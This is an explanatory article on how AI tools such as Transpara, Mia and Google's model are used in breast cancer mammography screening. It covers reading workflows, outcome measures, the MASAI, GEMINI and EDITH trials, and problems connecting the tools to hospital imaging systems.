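# How radiologists work with AI to detect breast cancer on mammograms

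## How is a mammogram read, and what does an AI tool add?

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Many countries invite women in middle and later life to have one every one to three years, whether or not they have symptoms, because breast cancer is easier to treat when found early. Norway and Germany invite women aged 50 to 69 every two years; Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74. A reader, usually a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images), then looks at the images and decides which women need further tests. Companies now sell artificial intelligence (AI) tools that analyse the same images, mark areas that might be cancer and give each examination a score for how suspicious it looks.

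### The examination

A standard screening examination takes two X-ray images of each breast, one from top to bottom (the craniocaudal view) and one at a slant (the mediolateral oblique view). The second angle helps because each image is flat, so normal tissue that overlaps in one view can hide a tumour or look like one. Digital breast tomosynthesis deals with the overlap more directly. The X-ray tube moves in an arc and takes a series of images, which a computer uses to reconstruct thin layers for the radiologist to scroll through. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations on AI, name longer reading times as one reason for the slow adoption of tomosynthesis.

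Readers look for masses (especially those with spiky edges), specks of calcium, places where the tissue departs from its normal pattern, and differences between the two breasts. Many harmless things look like these, and an earlier mammogram often resolves the doubt, since a speck that hasn't changed for years is less worrying than a new one. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI models had both ranked among the most suspicious 5%, from women who stayed free of cancer through later screening rounds. The two reviewing radiologists judged 93% of the examinations negative when they had earlier images and 58% when they didn't. They knew that none of the women had cancer, so both percentages are probably too high, but the gap between them is large.

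### From reading to biopsy

In Norway, two radiologists independently read each examination and score it from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a 2 or more, a consensus meeting decides whether to invite the woman back (a recall). At the recall visit, she has more detailed X-rays, ultrasound or both. If the finding still looks suspicious, a doctor takes a tissue sample with a needle (a biopsy), which is the only step that establishes whether she has cancer.

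Other programmes handle the middle steps differently. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes how, in Denmark, the most experienced radiologist settles disagreements alone as a third reader, which is called arbitration. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's verdict before giving their own, so the two opinions are not independent.

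*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that double reading is standard practice in more than 27 European countries and in Japan and Australia, and that it increases the number of cancers found by 6–15%. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis that found a gain of 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. Where screening finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, that is an increase of roughly 9%, which is within the 6–15% range.

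In the United States, only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram before the woman gets her result. *The AI-STREAM Study* tested AI under the same arrangement in South Korea's national programme. An AI tool gives a single reader a second opinion, while in Europe it might save some of the second reader's work.

### The BI-RADS categories

Radiologists in the United States, and many elsewhere, use the categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) to report their conclusions. The American College of Radiology (2025) announced the current version, v2025, on 1 December 2025.

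| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Not yet assessed | More imaging, or comparison with earlier images |
| 1 | Negative | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Essentially none | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Up to 2% | Early repeat imaging |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Over 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Over 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
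| 4C | High suspicion | Over 50%, under 95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proven by biopsy | Certain | Treatment |

A screening reader in the United States mostly chooses between BI-RADS categories 0, 1 and 2. A woman whose mammogram is scored 0 is called back for more imaging, and the higher categories are usually assigned after that. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, stress that readers should not put an already suspicious finding in category 0 but should give it a 4 or a 5 immediately. Norway uses a separate five-point scale, on which a 3 does not mean the same as a BI-RADS 3.

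BI-RADS also grades breast density, the amount of glandular and fibrous tissue relative to fat, from A to D. Dense tissue and most tumours both appear white on a mammogram. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) describes grade D as extremely dense, "which lowers the sensitivity of mammography".

### What the outcome measures mean for 10,000 women

In the control group of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8% and a specificity of 98.5% for this group. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the readers recall for more tests, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they do not recall. Suppose 10,000 women attend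 one round of screening, with rates close to those in this group, and 68 of them have a cancer that doctors will diagnose either through this screen or before the next one. The readers would recall 50 of the 68 women with cancer (73.8%), along with 149 of the 9,932 women without it (1.5%), who would have tests they did not need.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 50 | 149 | 199 |
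| Not recalled | 18 | 9,783 | 9,801 |
| Total | 68 | 9,932 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is 199 in 10,000, or 2.0%, and the cancer detection rate is 5.0 per 1,000. The 18 women with cancer whom the readers passed as normal (1.8 per 1,000) have interval cancers, which are found after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of recalled women who have cancer, is 50 of 199, or about 25%. The trial's control group had a similar PPV of 25.5%, with 262 cancers among 1,027 recalls (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

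Even at a specificity of 98.5%, false alarms outnumber detected cancers three to one, because the small error rate applies to a very large group. If readers became more cautious and recalled one more in every hundred healthy women, specificity would fall to 97.5% and 248 women would come back unnecessarily instead of 149. Even if this caution also caught all 18 missed cancers, PPV would fall to 68 out of 316, or 22%. Readers who recalled fewer women would spare some healthy women the visit but miss cancers whose signs are faint.

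The rarity of cancer also makes it hard to read mammograms well hour after hour. One examination in 147 contains a cancer, so a reader who gets through 50 an hour, the pace Lång and colleagues assume, sees one about every three hours. The reader may not learn of a missed cancer for a year or two.

Better reading could not have caught all 18 interval cancers. In retrospective studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram, which would be four or five of the 18. The others showed fainter signs or none, and some will have grown since that mammogram.

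These measures are hard to compare between programmes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a sensitivity of only 43.7% for first readers in English screening, but that study followed women for 39 months, so more cancers had time to appear and count as misses, and the figure is for the first reader alone. PPV depends on the step at which it is measured. For German double reading without AI, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a PPV of 14.9% among recalled women and 59.2% among those who went on to biopsy. A higher detection rate is not always better, because some cancers found by screening would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime (overdiagnosis).

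### The shortage of readers

Double reading the mammograms of 10,000 women means 20,000 readings before any consensus meeting. At 50 an hour, that takes 400 hours to find 50 cancers. The second reading accounts for 200 of those hours and, on the meta-analysis figure above, four or five of the cancers, so programmes short of staff look there to save time.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* reports that the United Kingdom has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. The shortfall was 29% a year earlier, and the College expects it to reach 40% by 2030. These figures cover all consultant radiologists. The College gives no separate shortfall for breast radiologists, but it forecasts that 22% of them will retire. Sweden, where the MASAI trial took place, has 27 radiologists per 100,000 people, compared with 10.3 in the United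 Kingdom.

AI has not yet reduced radiologists' workload much in British hospitals. Three-quarters of radiology departments use it for something, but nearly three-quarters of those that use it to help interpret images told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload.

### What the tool is

Software for marking mammograms existed before the current AI. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier computer-aided detection (CAD) programs flagged so many harmless spots that their benefits in screening did not justify the extra false positives and costs.

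Current tools use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on a mammogram whose outcome is known, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times. The medical knowledge comes from the labels attached to the training images. For an early version of one product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the developers used 31,604 mammograms with cancer and 19,625 with benign findings, on which 12 breast radiologists had outlined the lesions, according to *AI analytics can be used as imaging biomarkers for predicting invasive upgrade*. The makers of Transpara used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Their annotations of more than 10,000 cancers include regions on earlier mammograms where a tumour was already visible but radiologists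 had missed it.

The commercial systems most relevant here are Transpara, from ScreenPoint Medical in the Netherlands; Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from Lunit in South Korea; Vara, from Vara in Berlin; Mia, from Kheiron in Britain; and ProFound, from iCAD in the United States.

An AI tool typically marks suspicious regions and gives a score to each region and to the whole examination. In Transpara, the region scores run up to about 100. The company uses a private conversion table to turn the highest one into an examination score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations receive each score. Lunit's scores run from 0 to 100, and researchers usually use the highest score from any view as the woman's score. iCAD also sells a separate risk score. Unlike a suspicion score, which concerns the present images, it estimates a woman's short-term risk of a future diagnosis, as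 *From pixels to pathology* explains.

### Thresholds, and why 87 is not 87%

An AI tool's score ranks examinations, and someone has to choose the cut-off, or operating point, above which the tool flags one. With a lower cut-off, the tool catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Lunit's usual cut-off of 10 corresponded to about 90% sensitivity in the company's own tuning data, according to *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*.

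*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports that 10.5% of examinations in Norwegian data had Transpara's top score of 10. These included 90% of the cancers that screening had found and 45% of the interval cancers, which is why people hope AI can reduce misses. But a programme that recalled everyone with a 10 would bring back about 1,050 women in every 10,000, five times as many as the readers recalled in the worked example. MASAI used a much stricter threshold that flagged 1.2% of examinations, and these contained 56% of the cancers found in the AI group. A programme can also set two thresholds. *Code & supporting documents for "Nationwide real-world implementation of AI"* explains that in the German study of Vara, the software tagged about 60% of examinations as normal and had a warning ready for the most suspicious 1.5%. Each programme has to choose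 its thresholds using data from its own women and machines.

Researchers can measure how well a tool ranks cases, without choosing a threshold, by using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the tool scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0. The AUC doesn't account for how rare cancer is, so a tool with an excellent AUC can still raise mostly false alarms.

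Because cancer is rare among screened women, a score of 87 out of 100 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, though some publications print the scores with a percent sign. Suppose a developer tests a tool on a collection in which half of the examinations are from women with cancer, and 87 of every 100 examinations with that score are from women with cancer. At that score, women with cancer outnumber those without it by 6.7 to 1. Among the 10,000 screened women, however, those without cancer outnumber those with it by 146 to 1. If the images are otherwise alike, there is one woman with cancer for every 22 without it (146 ÷ 6.7) at the same score, a chance of about 4%.

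Real scores behave in this way. In MASAI's AI group the readers found cancer in one of every 14 women with Transpara's top score, and in 28% of those in the stricter 1.2%. Among women with scores of 1 to 7 they found one in about 5,000. (The readers could see the scores, which may have sharpened the contrast a little.)

An AI tool can also give the same lesion different scores on repeated X-rays. In *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) repeatedly X-rayed a model breast containing a spiky mass that radiologists considered highly suspicious. At normal clinical settings, with nothing changed between exposures, Transpara's score for the mass ranged from 33 to 56. This spread was wider than the researchers had expected and is a reason to distrust small differences between scores, although one artificial lesion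 cannot show how much scores vary in real women. In its recommendations, the European Society of Breast Imaging treats AI output as an optional aid that radiologists may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

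## At which point in the reading process is the AI used?

The same AI tool can leave readers' workload unchanged, cut it by almost half or increase it, depending on when in the reading process a programme uses it. Programmes and researchers have tried or proposed six arrangements, which differ in what readers know when they judge the images, who makes the final decision, and how many human readings each examination gets.

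### Marks during reading, or after it

In the simplest arrangement, the tool analyses the images beforehand and the radiologist sees its marks and scores on the screen while reading. The radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman. The number of readings stays the same, so any time saved has to come from faster reading. Schiaffino and colleagues cite studies in which AI shortened the reading of tomosynthesis by 23–29%, but for ordinary mammograms they cite one in which the times with and without AI were almost identical, at about two and a half minutes.

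A programme can also hold the marks back until the radiologist has judged an examination normal. The reader looks at unmarked images and records a verdict. If that verdict is normal but the tool's score is very high, a warning appears with the suspicious region outlined, and the same reader looks again and decides whether to change the verdict. The German PRAIM study of Vara used this kind of warning. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, mention a French study that tested AI similarly, as a safety net for mammograms classified as normal or benign. This approach keeps the tool from influencing the reader's first opinion, but the warning can correct only misses, because it never appears when the reader has raised a false alarm.

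### AI in place of the second reader

In programmes with double reading, the tool can take over the second reading. One person reads the examination without seeing the tool's output, and the tool separately compares its score with a threshold and returns "recall" or "no recall". If both results are "no recall", the woman goes back to routine screening. If they differ, the case goes to arbitration, where human readers see the first reader's opinion and the regions the tool has outlined. If both are "recall", some centres invite the woman back straight away, while others arbitrate every recall. The tool can't process some examinations, such as those of women with breast implants, and these still need a second human reader.

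A more cautious version replaces the second reader with AI only when the AI and the first reader both give a normal result. A second person reads all the other mammograms, so no woman is called back for more tests because of the AI's result alone. The AI can also read first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this order, with a human second reader who knew whether the first opinion came from software or a colleague.

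### Triage to one or two readers

With triage, the software scores each examination before anyone reads it. Low-scoring examinations then go to one reader and high-scoring ones to two, as in the MASAI trial. The score does not count as a reader's decision, so a high score alone does not send a case to arbitration unless the programme adds a rule to that effect.

Readers in MASAI could see the scores, which makes triage a form of decision support as well. They might read a low-scoring examination less attentively because they know it almost certainly contains no cancer, or more attentively because they know nobody else will check it.

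### AI as an extra reader

In this arrangement, two people read every examination and settle their disagreements without the AI. If the AI has flagged an examination that they decided not to recall, senior readers then review it with the AI's marks in view and make the final decision. This arrangement can only add readings and recalls. A programme would choose it to find more cancers, and would need enough senior readers to do the reviews.

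### Normal cases with no human reading

In the most radical arrangement, no radiologist reads the examinations that the AI scores lowest. A woman gets a normal result if her score falls below a threshold that people chose in advance. If the AI has missed a cancer, no reader can catch it at that screening.

Yao and Chae describe a simulation of this idea on 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations from Norway, in which only examinations with high scores would go to a radiologist. This would cut human readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Since each examination would otherwise get two readings, a 70% cut means that about 40% of examinations would go unread by a radiologist if the rest got one reader, or about 70% if the rest got two. In the worked example, where screening finds 50 cancers, a 2.7% loss would be one or two cancers.

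Schiaffino and colleagues describe a related approach called decision referral, in which the software decides the clearest cases and refers the uncertain ones to radiologists. In a German study of more than a million mammograms, this combination did better than unaided radiologists, but the software alone did worse.

### The workload arithmetic

If triage sends 90% of 10,000 examinations to one reader and 10% to two, the total is 11,000 readings (9,000 plus 2,000) instead of 20,000, a cut of 45%. This kind of triage can't cut the number of readings by more than half, however accurate the tool, because every examination still has at least one reader.

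| Arrangement | What readers see | Who decides on recall | Readings per 10,000 examinations, before arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | Images | The readers | 20,000 |
| Marks during reading | Images and marks together | The readers | 20,000 |
| Marks after a normal verdict | Images, then marks if the score is very high | The same readers | 20,000, plus second looks |
| AI as second reader | Images; arbiters also see marks | The reader, or arbiters if the results differ | 10,000 |
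| Triage, with 90% to one reader | Images and scores | The reader or readers | 11,000 |
| AI as extra reader | Images; arbiters also see marks | The readers, then arbiters for flagged cases | 20,000, plus extra reviews |
| No human reading for half the cases | Nothing, for the closed cases | A preset threshold, for the closed cases | 10,000, if the rest get two readers |

Arbitration is slow, so it changes these totals a good deal. Two related studies of Google's mammography AI in the National Health Service (NHS) count one arbitration as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, every 100 extra arbitrations per 10,000 women adds as much work as 500 readings, which reduces the saving by 2.5 percentage points. The 45% saving from triage would disappear if the tool's flags caused 1,800 extra arbitrations.

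*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the use of this tool as second reader at five English services. Per 10,000 women, ordinary readings fell from 20,000 to about 10,700, including second readings by people for women whose images the tool couldn't process. Arbitrations rose from about 620 to 990. If each arbitration counts as five readings, the total fell from 23,100 to 15,700, a saving of 32%, compared with 46% for ordinary readings alone. At services that let radiographers (who take the X-rays, and some of whom train to read them) do ordinary readings but not arbitration, part of the work would move from radiographers to the staff who are hardest to find.

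### GEMINI: 17 workflows tested on the same women

A randomised trial can usually compare ordinary reading with only one or two ways of using AI. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 17, running one live and working out the others from stored results. The evaluation, GEMINI, used the AI tool Mia in the screening service of NHS Grampian in north-east Scotland and covers 10,889 women who attended between February and October 2023. A data-transfer fault kept the images of nearly 5,000 other women from reaching Mia, and the tool left about a tenth of those it received unread because they fell outside its intended use.

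Two people read every examination without seeing Mia's output, and a third settled disagreements. The live workflow used AI as an extra reader. Whenever Mia flagged an examination that the readers had decided not to recall, two or three senior readers reviewed it, with up to three suspicious regions outlined in yellow. Of the 16 simulated workflows, one used Mia as an extra reader with a stricter threshold, five used it to replace the second reader for some examinations, and ten did both. The researchers specified all 16 before collecting data.

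Mia's flags led to 1,345 extra reviews, covering 12.4% of the women. The senior readers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra reviews raised the number detected by 10.4%, or one more per 1,000 women. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade, which makes it less likely that the tool mostly found harmless disease. Four of the 11 cases had already gone through ordinary arbitration without a recall.

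Finding each extra cancer took about 122 reviews and the recall of four women who did not have cancer. Of the women recalled after these reviews, 20% had cancer, close to the 21.9% for ordinary reading at the same centre. The senior readers finished 63% of the reviews within 30 seconds, and about 90% took no longer than an ordinary reading. In more than half of the cases they dismissed, they did so because the mammogram showed no notable change from an earlier one.

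| GEMINI workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reader (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra reader, stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| Mia as second reader when both results are normal | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Mia as second reader whenever it matches the first reader | One fewer | −5.8% | −44% |
| Main combination (first and third rows) | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |
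| Three other combinations | +8.5% to +9.4% | −2.9% to −5.6% | −33% to −36% |
| Remaining six combinations | +6.6% to +10.4% | +2.7% to +12.0% | −19% to −40% |

(The third and fourth rows each show one of several thresholds that the researchers tried. All changes are relative to routine double reading.)

In the main combination, Mia replaces the human second reader for examinations that both the first reader and Mia classify as normal. The programme loses the recalls that only the second reader would have prompted, but in these data none of those recalls had found a cancer that the programme would otherwise have missed. The extra reviews then add almost the same number of recalls, and 11 of the women recalled have cancer, so detection rises while total recalls stay about level.

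A centre with other priorities could choose differently. The largest saving in readings was 44%, with one cancer missed and no extra ones found. The three combinations in the sixth row improved every measure de Vries and colleagues tested, but missed one or two of the 11 added cancers.

The headline saving of 31% assumes that one person does each extra review. With two or three reviewers, as in GEMINI, the saving is 25% or 19%. The 31% figure also excludes women whose images Mia did not read. If a tenth of women keep two human readers, the saving across the whole programme falls from 31% to about 28%. However, the count treats a 20-second review the same as any other reading, which overstates the work the extra reviews add.

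The evidence for the gain in detection is stronger, because the live reviews actually found those 11 cancers, but that is a small number from one centre and one tool. We also don't yet know how many cancers both the readers and Mia missed, because the three-year follow-up for interval cancers was not complete.

### What a simulation leaves out

The simulated workflows assume that readers would have made the same decisions under a different arrangement. The first readers in GEMINI knew that a colleague would also read each examination. If they had known that software would do it instead, they might have recalled more women to be safe, or fewer because they trusted the tool to catch what they missed. If only the more suspicious examinations went to second readers, those readers would see cancer more often than they do now, which could also change their judgement. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge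 that their simulations could not fully capture such changes and treated readers' performance as independent of workload.

In GEMINI, routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the evaluation, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre. Delays to screening during the pandemic may explain the rise, but the researchers also suggest that readers may have done better because they knew about the evaluation. The centre pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones. If Mia took over the second reading, some novices would lose that partner for most of their work, and recorded decisions can't show how they would read without one.

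Arbitration is especially hard to simulate because it requires guessing how people will respond to a flag. In the simulation of five English services, one reader plus AI flagged 18–20% more cancers than two readers did, but this was before arbitration, so any benefit to women would depend on the arbiters' decisions.

### How arbiters treated the tool's flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this with real arbiters in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took past examinations of 50,000 women from two London screening centres, which overlap with the five services in the simulation, and analysed 45,602 after exclusions. Each woman was included in both arms. One arm used the original decisions of her two human readers, and the other used the first reader's decision and the output of Google's tool. When a centre's rules called for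 arbitration, a pair drawn from 22 accredited readers reviewed the case afresh. There were 3,449 arbitrations in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm.

The pairs of readers first looked at the current images and any from the previous screening round. Then they saw the paperwork with the human opinions and, in the AI arm, the regions the tool had outlined, but not its scores. They agreed on a decision and drew a box around any area they thought warranted recall. Their decisions did not affect the women's care. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so experienced users might behave differently.

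After arbitration, the gain seen earlier with AI had nearly disappeared. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI versus 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% versus 96.5%. Sensitivity was low in both arms because the 39-month follow-up includes cancers found at the next screening round. The difference in detection rates, 7.8 versus 7.6 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

| When doctors found the cancer | Two readers: before → after arbitration | Reader plus AI: before → after arbitration |
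|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screens (interval cancers) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screen | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

The figures are the share of cancers that at least one reader, human or AI, flagged for recall, followed by the share that the arbiters agreed to recall. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors found only later, at least twice the share that two human readers flagged. The arbiters then decided against recall for most of them.

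Warren and colleagues reviewed 93 women with cancer whom the tool had correctly flagged but the arbiters had decided not to recall. Eighty of these cancers were interval cancers or were found at the next screen. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the women. In 24 of these cases, the tool had marked the cancer in at least one view and marked nothing else. In another 20 it had marked the cancer and other places, and in four it had marked one of several cancers. In the remaining 36, its marks were in the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious at the marked spot in one of those 36 cases was right about that spot, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere in her breasts.

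Earlier images probably played a part too. Three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The readers knew that the tool analyses only the current examination, so they may have dismissed flags on findings that had not changed. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey, twelve said they thought the tool was unreliable in cases with earlier images, and twelve said it flagged too many calcifications.

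By overruling the tool, the arbiters also spared many healthy women a recall, so it would be unfair to call them simply too stubborn. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer. The tool had recommended recall for 3,124 of these examinations, and the arbiters correctly overruled it in 2,307 of them, or 74%. They spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each of the 93 women with cancer whom they wrongly let go. Recalling all 93 would not have guaranteed each of them an earlier diagnosis, since some of the signs may have been too slight for further tests to confirm.

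Arbitration increased much more at one centre than at the other. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, the number of arbitrations rose by 142%, from 891 to 2,158. At the centre that arbitrates every recall, it rose by only 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, because many of the disagreements would have gone to arbitration anyway. At both centres the second reader could normally see the first reader's opinion, which tends to reduce disagreements, but the tool did not have that information.

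Warren and colleagues put the saving at 36% and 44% of ordinary reading time, excluding arbitration. When the original workload includes arbitration, the savings calculated from their counts are 33% and 34%, close to the 32% in the simulation of five services.

Their proposals include fewer false marks, the use of earlier images, and a confidence value for each region. They also suggest sending cases with very high scores to recall without arbitration. This would prevent some of the tool's correct flags from being overruled, but nobody could stop a recall when a very high score was wrong.

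### What the authorities permit

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's regulation on detection and diagnosis software defines it as an aid that does not replace a clinician's complete review. The agency's separate regulation on triage software uses "triage" in a narrower sense than MASAI does. Such software can alert radiologists to an urgent examination so that they read it sooner, but it does not remove any examination from the reading list. Neither definition covers software that clears a mammogram as normal without a human reading it.

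The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines favour double reading over single reading, with disagreements settled by consensus or arbitration, but countries and regions organise their own programmes. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, think AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, provided that programmes closely monitor recalls, biopsies and cancer detection. They add that nobody yet knows the best way to introduce it. They find too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, but accept its use during reading. Some programmes already use AI. Denmark's Capital Region uses it in routine screening and has cut its reading workload by about a third, according to de Vries and colleagues.

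The NHS Breast Screening Programme requires two human readers, so a British service could not adopt AI as its second reader, or triage mammograms to a single reader, without a change to the national guidelines. Zhang Jiawei (2026), in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports a University of Cambridge statement that the NHS will change its procedures only if evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice. A large trial has just begun to collect that evidence.

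### The EDITH trial

The AI trial EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 with £10 million of public money. The UK government's press release, *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, said it would involve nearly 700,000 women. The trial's official registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. These are in England for now, but the researchers will explore adding centres in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to the Health Research Authority, which oversees medical research in England.

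EDITH randomises whole clinic days, so all women screened at a centre on the same day are in the same group unless they opt out. One group gets ordinary double reading. In another, AI replaces the second reader. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes this to women as AI looking, after the NHS expert, for cancers the expert might have missed. This description is accurate but incomplete, because it could also apply to AI being added to the usual two readers.

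In the third group, the tool scores each examination first. One person reads the examination if the score is low and two if it is high, and all readers know the AI result. Examinations with a very high score always go to arbitration, even if the readers see nothing wrong. At least one person reads every examination in all three groups, so EDITH does not test having AI close normal cases without a human reader.

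Each centre will use one randomly allocated AI tool in both AI groups. The researchers will compare each group with ordinary double reading. They regard detecting one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, which is the difference MASAI found and would mean about 220 extra cancers detected in a group of about 220,000 women. They will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000 women. Women whose images the tool can't process will have two human readers but still count in their assigned group, so the results will cover everyone who attends, unlike GEMINI's main figures.

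The registration also lists arbitration rates, workload and readers' behaviour among the outcomes, so EDITH should be able to test the savings the simulations predict. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, with an analysis of detection and recall soon afterwards. Counting interval cancers will take at least three more years, so the final results will come in late 2031 at the earliest.

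## How does the tool connect to the hospital's imaging systems?

Every way of using AI in screening requires a result for the right woman before somebody has to act on it. The images have to go from the X-ray machine to the AI tool, and the tool's marks or score have to go to the screen where the radiologist reads the mammograms. In GEMINI, the Scottish evaluation, the images of nearly three in ten women never reached the AI tool.

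### From the X-ray machine to the AI server

Mammography machines save their images in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the usual standard for medical images. Each DICOM file holds the picture and a set of labels, such as the woman's identity, the date, which breast was imaged and the angle of view. A machine can produce two versions of each picture. The "for processing" version is close to the detector's raw measurements, and the "for presentation" version has its contrast and sharpness adjusted for human viewing. Radiologists read the "for presentation" version, but some tools analyse the "for processing" version. iCAD's *PowerLook DICOM Conformance Statement Revision E* (2023) describes a system that receives "for processing" images, looks for suspicious areas and sends on its findings.

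The images normally go to the PACS, which stores them and supplies the reading screens. A forwarding rule then sends a copy of each screening mammogram to the AI server, which may be in the hospital or in the cloud. If the rule leaves out a machine or the connection drops, the AI server has no record that anything is missing. iCAD warns that compliance with DICOM does not guarantee that two systems will work together, so hospitals have to test each connection themselves.

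Google's tool ran in the background at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24, without influencing any decisions. A relay computer in the hospital checked the screening software for new clinic lists, fetched the images and clinical data, replaced the women's identities with codes and sent everything to the cloud. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI result was typically ready 17.7 minutes after the X-ray, and the middle half of results took between 8.5 and 37.6 minutes. The first human reading typically came two days after the X-ray, so a result could be many hours late without delaying anyone. A half-hour delay would matter in a clinic where the radiologist reads the images while the woman waits.

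Removing names from mammograms protects privacy, but the hospital then has to match each result to the right woman. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), an organisation that works on connecting medical software, notes that removing and restoring identities adds work and risk. A radiologist might spot a mix-up if the AI's mark fell outside the breast, but a mark on ordinary tissue would look like another false alarm.

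### Earlier images and examinations the tool can't read

The PACS also fetches a woman's earlier mammograms for the reader. Google's tool and Mia analyse only the current ones. MammoScreen 4, another commercial tool, can include earlier examinations if they are compatible, according to a copy of its American clearance published by Innolitics. If the earlier images are at another hospital, such a tool has fewer images to analyse, and the reader needs to know that. The DICOM report format for mammography lists the images that the software used, with their dates, so an image viewer could show whether they included earlier ones.

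The software checks that an examination falls within the tool's intended use before analysing it. Google's tool rejected images smaller than 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. It also rejected examinations with missing or extra views, those of women with breast implants, and those that the first reader had sent back for repeat X-rays. GEMINI sent Mia only examinations with exactly one of each of the four standard views. An extra picture, perhaps taken because the first was blurred, can therefore leave a woman without an AI result.

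### The transfer failure in GEMINI

In GEMINI, the hospital removed the women's identities before sending the images to Mia's cloud service. The results came back to the Scottish screening system through a gateway computer. Of the 17,421 women who attended, 93 opted out and the researchers excluded 175 whose X-rays had technical problems. The AI never received the images for 4,992 of the remaining 17,153 women (29.1%). De Vries and colleagues traced this to an old, unforeseen coding error that made the mammographer's session (the mammographer is the person taking the X-rays) time out after 30 minutes of inactivity.

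Mia's own criteria then excluded another 1,260 examinations, or 10.4% of those remaining. The final evaluation covered 63% of the women who could have taken part.

The lost transfers could have distorted the results if they had affected a particular kind of woman. De Vries and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared women affected by the fault with those who were not. In both groups, human readers detected about ten cancers per 1,000 women and the median age was 60. The recall rates were 4.2% and 4.4%.

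Because of the fault, these women missed the extra check. If Mia had read nine-tenths of the missing examinations and added cancers at the same rate as in those it did read, it would have led to four or five more diagnoses. All the women still had two human readers, so their care met the usual standard. If Mia had replaced the second human reader, nearly 5,000 women would have had only one reading unless somebody noticed the fault.

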